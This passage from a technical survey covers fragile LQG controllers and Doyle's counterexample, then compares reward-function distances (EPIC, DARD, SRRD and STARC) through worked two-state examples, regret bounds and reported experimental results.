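The last coefficient is positive only if m is below 1 + 1/(df). The other coefficient sets a lower limit on m, and that limit also approaches 1 when d and f are both large. Since d and f grow without limit as σ and q grow, Doyle could make the tolerable error in either direction as small as he liked.

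Even ordinary weights give a fragile loop. *doyle counterexample*, a set of notes addressed to Doyle, calculates that with q = σ = 1 the loop with the filter is stable for m from 0.92 to 1.06. With the same cost and both states measured, the range is from 0.47 to infinity. At σ = 10¹², an increase in m of about two parts in ten million destabilises the loop with the filter.

A controller that is optimal for a stated cost is therefore not necessarily robust. The cost is an average over noise on the nominal plant and does not account for behaviour on a slightly different plant. The plant in the example is unstable, but Doyle notes that stable plants can give equally small margins. Learning the controller by trial and error on the nominal plant does not help, because an algorithm that succeeds in minimising the same cost approaches the same fragile controller.

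Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, calls the regulator's margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" for this reason. That is too strong for machines whose states can all be measured, because the guarantee holds for them. Doyle's counterexample also rules out only a margin that holds for every plant and cost. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller tolerates sufficiently small modelling errors, where the size it can tolerate depends on the plant and the cost.

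The problem occurs in real designs. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) calculates LQG controllers for the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO and compares them with the current hand-tuned controller. Every LQG controller that beats the hand-tuned one on both performance measures has poor phase margins, and the margins get worse as the design puts more weight on the detector's range. Adding a limit on an H-infinity norm to the optimisation improves the margins.

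Fragile controllers also take more data to learn. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the extra cost of any linear controller learned from N recorded runs, once N is large enough. The bound is proportional to the cost's sensitivity to model errors, divided by N and by the information each run gives about the unknown parameters. In a discrete-time variant of Doyle's example, the unknown parameter is the input gain, and a single number s sets both the sensor noise and the weight on control effort. As s shrinks, the sensitivity grows like s^(−3/2), while the information per run levels off. Making s a hundred times smaller therefore requires about a thousand times as many runs for the same extra cost.

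As a remedy, Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), the counterexample led to much research in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins. In loop transfer recovery, the engineer designs the filter as if a strong disturbance entered through the plant's input, which makes the filter rely less on its model of what the input does. In the calculations in *doyle counterexample* for the same plant, the loop tolerates gain factors from 0.52 to 6.05 with a fictitious intensity of 10⁶, and from 0.47 to 167 with 10¹². The filter is no longer optimal for the actual noise, so the engineer accepts a higher cost on the nominal plant in return for a loop that tolerates errors in the model.

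## EPIC and DARD, the first distances between reward functions

An engineer can compare two quadratic costs for a linear plant by solving for the optimal controller under each. But most reinforcement learning environments have no formula for the optimal policy. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which they believed was the first method to evaluate reward functions quantitatively without training a policy.

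### Scale and shaping

Let R be the true reward in the two-state environment, which pays 1 for staying in A, 2 for staying in B and nothing for moving. The straight-line distance from R to 100R is 221. The distance from 0.001R to −0.001R is only 0.004, even though the change of sign reverses the ranking of policies.

A useful distance has to ignore positive scaling and potential shaping. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, shaping adds

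[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

With γ below 1, the first term on the right fades as the path grows longer, so shaping changes the return of every policy by −Φ(s₀). This was zero in the earlier example, where the agent started in A. If it starts in B, where Φ is 10, every return falls by 10:

| Policy, starting in B | Return under the true reward | Return under the shaped reward |
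|---|---|---|
| Stay in B | 20 | 10 |
| Go to A and stay | 9 | −1 |
| Move back and forth | 0 | −10 |

Designers use potential shaping to make learning easier, for instance by rewarding a robot for each step towards its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that any other added term will, for some reward and transition probabilities, replace the optimal policies with entirely different ones, a result that Gleave and colleagues rely on. Someone who knows nothing about the environment can therefore treat two rewards as equivalent only if they differ by positive scaling and potential shaping. EPIC is designed so that these two changes do not affect the distance.

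### How EPIC compares two rewards

EPIC first puts each reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of a reward. Draw two states X and X′ and an action U independently from chosen distributions. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, U, X′)] − E[R(s, U, X′)] − γE[R(X, U, X′)].

Let m(s) = E[R(s, U, X′)] be the average reward for leaving state s. The canonical form adds γm(s′) − m(s) and a constant to R, so it is itself a shaped version of R. Shaping R beforehand with a potential Φ lowers each m(s) by Φ(s), up to a constant, so these added terms cancel the shaping.

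In the two-state environment, let X and X′ be A or B with equal probability. Under the true reward, m(A) is 0.5, m(B) is 1 and the overall average is 0.75. Under the shaped reward, which pays 9 for moving from A to B, they are 5, −4.5 and 0.25. The canonical reward for moving from A to B is the same in both cases:

- True reward: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.75 = −0.275
- Shaped reward: 9 + 0.9 × (−4.5) − 5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.275

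The other three transitions also agree, with 0.275 for staying in A, 1.225 for staying in B and −1.225 for moving from B to A.

The second step measures how well two canonical rewards correlate over a coverage distribution, a distribution of transitions that the user chooses. If ρ is their Pearson correlation, the distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

EPIC ignores scale because correlation does. Its formula also has a geometric meaning close to that of the gap metric. If we subtract the averages and treat the canonical rewards as vectors, ρ is the cosine of the angle between them and D is the sine of half that angle. The gap metric uses the sine of the whole angle because a plant's graph has no direction. A reward and its negative point in opposite directions, so their EPIC distance is 1, the maximum.

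With equal weight on the four transitions, EPIC corrects the ranking that straight-line distance got wrong:

| Compared with the true reward | Straight-line distance | EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the true reward | 221 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 13.5 | 0 |
| Harmful proxy | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Negative of the true reward | 4.5 | 1 |

### A bound on regret

EPIC also limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward perfectly. Let π₁ and π₂ be optimal for R₁ and R₂. In a finite environment, Gleave and colleagues prove that

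J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16 K ‖R₁‖₂ D(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ).

The number K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two policies make. At every time step, neither policy can make any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that either policy makes, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

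The theorem guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but its bound on regret can be too large to be useful. For the proxy in the two-state example, K is 4. Taking ‖R₁‖₂ as the root-mean-square reward, which is 1.1, gives a bound of about 170. The actual regret is 8, and no policy can have a regret above 18.

A tighter bound needs coverage that resembles the behaviour of the optimised policies, but that behaviour is unknown before training. Engineers faced the same circularity when choosing weights for the ν-gap. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions, for example from an agent that acts at random.

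### Predicting the result of training

Gleave and colleagues first tested whether EPIC, estimated from samples, gives equivalent rewards a distance near zero. In a task where an agent accelerates along a line towards the origin, the estimated distance between a sparse reward and its shaped version was below 0.001. A distance based on the correlation between total episode rewards was 0.56 for such a pair, because the starting position varied and shaping changes each episode's total by an amount that depends on where it starts. A numerical search for the closest equivalent reward gave a distance of 0.58. The search took 31 hours to compare all the rewards in the task, while EPIC took less than two.

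They then tested prediction in a maze where a simulated point must go round a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data: one by regression on reward labels, one from preferences between pairs of trajectories, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. They also designed a deliberately misleading fifth reward, Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. They trained new policies on each reward, with nine random seeds, and scored them with the true reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

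| Reward used in training | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

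The test covers only four learned rewards, two good and two bad. Their distances fall in the same order as their returns in the original maze. EPIC also separates the good rewards from the bad ones in the changed maze, where a policy from the original maze would run into the wall. Distance is little help in comparing the two good rewards, and in the changed maze the preference reward did better than the true one.

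The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The rewards were adequate for the transitions those policies made but failed when a new policy explored other transitions. Similarly, in control, a model fitted with one controller in the loop can fail when the controller changes.

The Mirage reward shows how strongly the EPIC distance depends on which transitions are covered. A randomly acting agent seldom reaches the false goal, so with random behaviour Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was smaller than that of any learned reward, although training on Mirage was disastrous. An expert's trajectories avoid the false goal almost entirely and gave a distance of 0.00005. Only a mixture of random and expert behaviour revealed the difference, because the expert's actions took the agent round the wall and the random ones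 then moved it off the path to the true goal. Gleave and colleagues point out that no black-box test, including training a policy and watching it, can detect errors on transitions that never occur in the test.

### One environment or all of them

EPIC's canonical form does not use the environment's transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a reward that works during training may fail after deployment. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, so its behaviour looks perfect. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

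Another example uses a grid of nine cells. Two rewards have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. But one of them includes a cliff with a penalty of 4, so when the agent can slip, the best policy for that reward takes a safer route with a penalty of 1. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27. An evaluator who trained policies only in the environment without slipping could wrongly conclude that the rewards are equivalent.

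The objection is that a user who knows the environment wants to know what will happen there. Suppose the agent in the two-state environment can choose "stay" or "move", and both actions always succeed. A learned reward agrees with the true one on everything that can happen, but gives 10 for choosing "stay" in A and ending up in B. Since this never happens, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Yet EPIC draws actions and next states independently, so it includes the impossible transition when it averages the reward over transitions from A. The resulting distance is 0.61, far more than the 0.23 for the harmful proxy. EPIC is therefore not complete, because it can be positive for rewards with the same policy ordering.

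The EPIC distance can also be nearly zero for two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the agent chooses left or right and a fair coin then determines the next state. Two rewards give 100 for heads and −100 for tails, but one adds 1 for left and the other adds 1 for right. No policy can influence the coin, so only the bonus depends on the policy, and a policy that is best under one reward is worst under the other. With equal weight on every combination of action and coin result, the EPIC distance is 0.005. The regret bound still holds because it is proportional to the size of the rewards, which comes mostly from the coin. But an agent that optimizes the wrong reward loses everything its choices could have gained, so EPIC is not sound either.

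The right answer depends on whether the environment will change. If the agent might later learn to control the coin, the two rewards would agree on almost everything that mattered, so a small distance would be appropriate. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. For example, if actions do not affect the next state, any two rewards that depend only on states give zero regret, however much they differ.

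### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, which is a particular problem for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contain nothing like this, so the reward model's score for it is arbitrary.

Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, requires a model of the environment that predicts the next state from a state and an action. It replaces the canonical form with

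R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, U, Y)] − E[R(s, U, X)] − γE[R(X, U, Y)],

where X is now a state that can follow s and Y one that can follow s′. The second step, the correlation, stays the same. The transitions from s to X and from s′ to Y are possible according to the model. The transition from X to Y may not be, but X and Y are usually near each other, so the reward model is less likely to be far outside its training data.

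Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In one, an agent steers to a goal among bouncing balls. In the other, a robot arm reaches for a target. They made one reward by hand that matched the true reward on possible transitions, apart from harmless shaping, and was random on impossible ones. They also learned rewards by regression and from preferences, and trained an extra regression model on randomly combined states like those EPIC uses. The distances below are from the true reward, using a coverage distribution produced by random actions. Higher returns are better.

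| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random on impossible transitions | 0.00 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Regression on EPIC's transitions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

Training on the true reward gave returns of 9.6 with the balls and 82.4 with the arm. The regression models had learned a shaped version of this reward, and shaped rewards can be easier to optimise.

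The results support the diagnosis. EPIC put the ordinary regression model far from the true reward, although policies trained on it did well, and the distance fell nearly to zero when the model's training data included EPIC's artificial transitions. For the arm, EPIC also put the preference model closer to the true reward than the regression model, although the preference model led to a much lower return. DARD ranked the two models correctly, but its distances were 0.05 and 0.06 even though one return was less than half the other. Replacing the exact model of the environment with a learned one hardly changed the results in most cases.

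In a broader test, Wulfe and colleagues trained policies for the arm on 128 randomly generated rewards. Rewards with a small DARD distance from the true one generally produced policies with high returns, and much of this relationship depended on whether the reward favoured or penalised reaching the target. Some distant rewards still led to high returns, and some close ones gave poor policies because they were so sparse that training had not yet succeeded.

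DARD works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, because its local averages cancel most of the signal and leave the reward model's noise. As a result, a regression model in the maze from the EPIC experiments had a DARD distance of 0.20 and an EPIC distance of 0.01. Making each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, reduced the DARD distance to 0.02.

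An error in the environment model can also hide an important difference between rewards. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts collisions because the data contain so few. DARD may then treat two rewards that differ only on collisions as equivalent, unless the coverage data include collisions. DARD also compares rewards in only one environment, so its result may not hold if that environment changes after deployment.

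DARD does not fully exclude impossible transitions either. In the two-state example, the meaningless score of 10 still enters through the last average, which pairs states that follow s with states that follow s′. With Wulfe and colleagues' sampling rule, DARD is 0.54, only slightly less than EPIC's 0.61.

The same average makes it harder to prove a regret bound for DARD. Wulfe and colleagues prove that DARD is a pseudometric and is unaffected by shaping, but give no regret bound. The proof of EPIC's bound relies on the canonical reward being a shaped version of the original, so that both rank policies the same way. DARD's last term depends jointly on s and s′ in a way that a potential generally cannot reproduce, so the transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original.

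*A general framework for reward function distances* criticises EPIC and DARD for being ad hoc and for covering only some of the transformations that matter. It proposes a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case.

### Comparing rewards from sparse samples

Both distances also assume that the user can look up the reward for every transition the averages need, but often the user has only a recorded sample of transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid with 100 cells, which has at least 10,000 combinations of starting cell, action and next cell. An agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them.

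Missing transitions stop the canonical form from removing all the shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrate this by adding shaping with random potentials to a constant reward over eight states. The canonical reward for a given transition should be the same whatever the potentials. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation under EPIC was zero with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

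The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes averages over states that follow one another in the sample. It starts with the average rewards for leaving s′ and s, as DARD does, and with an average over the whole sample, as EPIC does. Because these averages involve different sets of states, some of the shaping remains, and SRRD adds four more averages to cancel it. Six of the formula's eight terms use only transitions that fit the environment's normal behaviour. The other two may need transitions missing from the sample, but the formula is designed so that the sample is likely to contain at least some of the transitions they use.

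Nyanhongo and colleagues support this design with a theorem that bounds the ratio of the remaining shaping to the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the upper bound is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the proof uses the same worst-case value for the remaining shaping, 2M, for all three distances. The ratios differ because the proof divides by the largest possible canonical reward, which grows with the number of terms in the formula. Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove a regret bound like EPIC's, with 32 in place of 16, under additional assumptions about the sampled states.

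The experiments are better evidence for SRRD. In one, Nyanhongo and colleagues took separate samples from two equivalent rewards, so the correct distance was zero. On a 20-by-20 grid and in a version of the bouncing-balls task, SRRD approached zero with less data than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the sample contained less than 10% of all transitions, and EPIC did little better than a correlation with no correction for shaping.

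In the other experiment, they identified agents by assigning each reward to the agent whose known rewards were closest to it. They used seven domains, ranging from grids to the game StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. With hand-specified rewards in StarCraft II, SRRD identified 76.5% correctly, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD. On the hospital records, the corresponding figures were 59.2%, 56.5% and 57.3%.

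SRRD's advantage depends on the rewards differing mainly by shaping. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise up to five times the largest reward, all three distances did about as badly as the plain correlation. Neither of the main experiments trained new policies on the rewards and measured the loss, so neither shows whether SRRD predicts regret better than EPIC or DARD.

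## STARC, a reward distance that is both necessary and sufficient for low regret

The EPIC distance can be large between two rewards that rank all policies the same way, and nearly zero between two that rank them in opposite orders. Both failures occur because EPIC is unaffected by scaling and potential shaping, but is affected by a third kind of change that, in a known environment, also preserves a reward's ordering of policies. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, is unaffected by all three.

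### The third harmless change

Suppose that action a in state s leads to a random next state S′. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a.

For example, a reward of 1 for every button press is equivalent to a reward of 100 only when the press opens a door, if 1% of presses do. The two are equivalent because the return is an expected total, so only the average reward per press matters. Impossible transitions don't affect the average, so S′-redistribution can change their rewards freely.

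Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a given finite environment where the agent can reach every state, two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution.

The reason is easiest to see with occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure η lists how often the policy makes each transition, counting a transition at time t as γ^t. The policy's return is the sum of each transition's reward times its occupancy, or J(π) = η · R. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, an agent that goes from A to B and stays there has an occupancy of 1 for moving to B and 9 for staying in B. Under the true reward, its return is 1 × 0 + 9 × 2 = 18.

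Always staying in A gives an occupancy of 10 for that transition. Moving back and forth gives about 5.3 for moving to B and 4.7 for moving to A. The occupancy measure of every other policy is a weighted average of these three, so the set of all occupancy measures is a triangle. In larger environments, it is a higher-dimensional solid with flat faces.

A reward defines the direction across this triangle in which the return rises fastest. Two rewards order all the points in the same way only if they define the same direction. The part of a reward at right angles to the triangle doesn't affect the ordering, and it consists of the changes that S′-redistribution and potential shaping can make. Counting dimensions shows this. With two states, two actions and two next states, a reward has eight entries. S′-redistribution can change it in four independent ways, one for each pair of state and action,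 and potential shaping adds two more, one for each state. The two remaining dimensions are those of the triangle.

### Building the distance in three steps

The first step puts each reward into a canonical form that is the same for all rewards related by shaping and S′-redistribution. Choose any policy π and use it for every reward. Let V(s) be the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The value-adjusted form is

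c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s).

This is how much the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. Averaging over S′ removes S′-redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers each V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the terms that shaping added to the reward.

Let π choose between staying and moving at random in the two-state environment. Under the true reward, V(A) is 7.25 and V(B) is 7.75. The canonical value of staying in A is therefore 1 + 0.9 × 7.25 − 7.25 = 0.275. The other values follow in the same way:

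| | True reward | Harmful proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.275 | 0.478 |
| Move from A to B | −0.275 | −0.478 |
| Stay in B | 1.225 | 0.573 |
| Move from B to A | −1.225 | −0.573 |

The second step removes scale by dividing each column by its size. With the L2 norm, the sizes are 1.776 and 1.054. After the division, the values for staying are 0.155 and 0.690 under the true reward and 0.453 and 0.543 under the proxy.

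The third step measures the distance between the two normalised columns, which is 0.470. Halving this puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, so the proxy is 0.235 from the true reward. As with EPIC, this distance is the sine of half the angle between the two canonical rewards.

The proxy's EPIC distance is the same, because the random policy here makes both next states equally likely, as EPIC's averages do. The two distances differ in the cases where EPIC failed:

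| Pair of rewards | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| True reward and its shaped version | 0 | 0 |
| True reward and harmful proxy | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| True reward and a copy with a score of 10 on an impossible transition | 0.61 | 0 |
| Opposite bonuses for left and right, hidden by a large coin-toss reward | 0.005 | 1 |

In the last pair, averaging over the coin gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right under one reward function, and the reverse under the other, so their canonical forms are exact opposites.

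STARC is a family of distances because each step allows a choice. The first step can use any linear canonical form that removes shaping and S′-redistribution and nothing else, the second can use any norm, and the third can use any distance equivalent to a norm. One alternative canonical form maps R to the reward with the smallest L2 norm among all those that differ from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution. It gives tighter regret bounds, but Skalse and colleagues found that it took too much computation to use in their experiments.

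### Why a small distance is necessary and sufficient

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance d is both sound and complete. This means that L · d ≤ W ≤ U · d for some positive constants L and U, where W is the worst normalised loss over all pairs of policies.

To prove soundness, suppose two standardised rewards differ by at most δ on every transition. The occupancies of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its two returns differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). If π₂'s return is at least as high as π₁'s under R₂, it is at most 2δ/(1 − γ) lower under the standardised R₁. Canonicalising a reward shifts the returns of all policies by the same amount, and normalising multiplies them by a constant. The proof then converts the loss back to the original scale and compares it with the range of returns, which is a norm on canonical rewards.

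To prove completeness, the paper finds two policies such that switching from one to the other loses a lot of return under R₁ without lowering the return under R₂. The set of occupancy measures always contains a ball of its own dimension. Let θ be the angle between the directions that R₁ and R₂ define across this set. The ball has a diameter along which the return under R₂ stays constant, so the policies at its two ends tie under R₂, but their returns under R₁ differ by an amount proportional to sin θ. If θ exceeds 90°, the diameter that points along R₁ gives an even larger loss. Since θ is at least a constant times the STARC distance, a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible.

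In the two-state environment, the constants follow from the triangle. W is always between 1 and 2.7 times the distance d calculated above, leaving aside rewards that rate all policies alike. For the harmful proxy, W is 0.45, or 1.9 times d.

The constants can be much worse in other environments. Suppose the agent hardly ever reaches B, whatever it does. Two rewards might agree on a large advantage for staying in B and disagree on a small advantage in A. The distance between them is small because the large advantage dominates both canonical forms, but the choice in A determines nearly the whole return, so U must be large. The theorems guarantee that the constants exist in every finite environment, but a numerical bound on regret requires finding their values.

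Any two sound and complete distances d₁ and d₂ agree up to constant factors. The proof takes one line, since the same W lies between the bounds of both:

d₁ ≤ W/L₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂,

and the same holds with the distances exchanged. All such distances therefore agree on which sequences of rewards converge, much as the requirements of feedback determine a single coarsest topology on plants. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. That holds for the form of the guarantee, but a constant factor can matter a great deal in practice, as their own experiment shows.

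### The correlation experiment

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 pseudometrics on randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They built most of the distances by combining six options for canonicalising a reward, one of which leaves it unchanged, with different norms for the second and third steps. For each of 192 environments, they drew 16 pairs of random rewards. Independently drawn rewards are nearly always far apart, so they moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps, which gave 49,152 comparisons in total.

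To measure regret, they found the optimal policy for each reward and scored it under the other reward. They then divided each loss by the range of returns and averaged the two results. The table shows how strongly the distances correlated with this regret. In each row, the best and worst results are for distances that include the normalising step.

| Canonical form | L2 norm in both steps | Best norms | Worst norms |
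|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| STARC, value-adjusted | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

Skalse and colleagues emphasise the comparison in the first column because EPIC and DARD originally used the L2 norm. STARC reached a correlation of 0.873 with the L1 norm, which adds up absolute differences. DARD with better norms did slightly better than STARC with L2, so the choice of norm accounts for much of the gap between the methods. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance outside the STARC family. It leaves out the average over next states but weights transitions by their probability when measuring distance.

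STARC's clearest advantage is that it depends less on the choice of norm. It outperformed EPIC in 40 of 42 combinations when both used the same norms. But its correlations still ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 across distances that are equivalent under the uniqueness theorem.

The design of the test also favours STARC. About 84% of the transitions in these environments were practically impossible, but their random rewards were as large as those of other transitions. EPIC counts these rewards, which STARC ignores. Learned reward models can contain the same kind of noise, but STARC would have a smaller advantage over EPIC on rewards without it. The experiment also measures regret only for optimal policies, whereas the theorems concern the worst pair of policies, optimal or not.

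Nyanhongo and colleagues call STARC's improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal and object to the extra computation. The value-adjusted form needs V for each reward, and estimating V takes repeated passes over the environment, while EPIC and DARD only average samples. Nyanhongo and colleagues argue that this partly defeats the purpose of a distance that avoids training a policy. Estimating V is still easier than training, because π stays fixed and can simply choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues also point out that V can be computed in a different environment, chosen to make the calculation easy.

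### A distance of zero estimated at 0.9

In large or continuous environments, users can only estimate the distance. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, where a simulated robot arm has to touch a target. Each state in Reacher consists of 11 continuous numbers. They trained a neural network to approximate V for the random policy and estimated the norms from sampled transitions. They did not halve the distance, so their scale runs from 0 to 2.

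| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Shaped version | 0.90 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the method adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive, but this does not explain why the last estimate is too small. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both results, because they make the rewards look closer to unrelated. This pushes every estimate towards √2, the distance between two rewards at right angles.

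Skalse and colleagues consider the errors unimportant for ranking rewards. But the regret bound depends on the actual distance, so an estimator that returns 0.9 for a perfect match cannot be used to check whether a single learned reward is close enough to the intended one.

### Inferring rewards under wrong assumptions

Researchers have used STARC distances to derive stopping rules for training on a proxy reward and to study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent chooses actions given its reward. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the return of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β sets how consistently the agent picks good actions.

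Real people do not follow such formulas exactly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the behavioural model is slightly wrong. They assumed unlimited data, so the wrong model is the only source of error. They could not have answered this question with EPIC, because two rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution can be almost as far apart as EPIC allows, even though both lead to the same behaviour under any such formula.

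An error in β is harmless. Doubling the reward doubles Q, so the error changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

A wrong discount factor is much more serious. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.91 can go from a start state to a goal either directly or through a middle state. Adding 0.91x to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting x from the reward for leaving it is potential shaping, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. But an observer who believes the discount factor is 0.90 calculates that the detour has gained 0.91x − 0.90x = 0.01x, which is 10 when x = 1,000 and −10 when x = −1,000.

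Making x large enough in both directions gives two rewards that produce identical behaviour in the agent but are nearly opposite by the observer's measure. The observer infers the same reward in both cases, so by the triangle inequality the inferred reward cannot be much closer than 0.5 to both. Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent's actions have any influence on the next state, any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5. They describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, and a right angle gives 0.71.

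The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, but on a grid without slipping, the first gives 1 for going right and the second gives −1.

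Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If the part of the reward that affects decisions is tiny, an agent acts almost at random, and reversing the reward hardly changes what it does. Excluding small rewards does not help, because shaping or S′-redistribution can make a reward large while that part stays tiny, as in the coin-toss example. Skalse and Abate show that this problem affects every behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward.

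These results prove that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. The example with the discount factor needs bonuses and penalties of about 1,000 that almost cancel, and few people would propose such a reward to describe human preferences. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards might rule out such pairs, provided the true reward stays in the set. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors, but a more accurate one reduced them. The worst-case theorems are consistent with this kind of gradual improvement but do not guarantee it.

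### One environment and all pairs of policies

The guarantees assume finitely many states and actions and a single agent, so the theorems would not apply in Reacher even if the distance were exact. Like DARD, STARC also compares rewards in only one environment, so a small distance may not stay small after deployment. Skalse and colleagues reply that a user can calculate the distance in the environment where the agent will work, but this requires being able to sample from that environment in advance.

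A stricter distance would compare policy orderings in every environment at once. Two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling agree in every environment, because S′-redistribution is the only one of the three changes that depends on the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues show that other pairs of rewards can also agree everywhere. Suppose action a in some state can lead to state X, state Y or elsewhere. One reward gives 1 for reaching X this way and 0.1 for reaching Y, the other gives 0.1 for X and 1 for Y, and both give 0 for every other transition.

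Shaping and scaling cannot turn one of these rewards into the other. But in any environment, each reward gives a fixed average amount every time the agent takes the action. If the action can lead to X or Y, this amount is positive under both rewards, and a policy is better the more often it takes the action, with early uses counting more. The two rewards therefore order policies identically in every environment, although their EPIC distance is positive. As of 2025, the exact conditions for such agreement were an open question, which would have to be answered before a distance could be based on them.

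EPIC does offer a weaker guarantee across environments. Skalse and colleagues extend its regret bound to all pairs of policies, with the same constant for all environments that share the same states, actions and discount factor. But the bound is relative to the size of the reward, so it is of little use in cases like the coin toss.

The opposite approach is to loosen the requirement. STARC covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no sensible training process would produce. Raising the proxy's reward for staying in B to 1.12 removes a perfect optimiser's regret but only reduces the STARC distance from 0.235 to 0.227. A distance based only on optimal policies would reflect the improvement.

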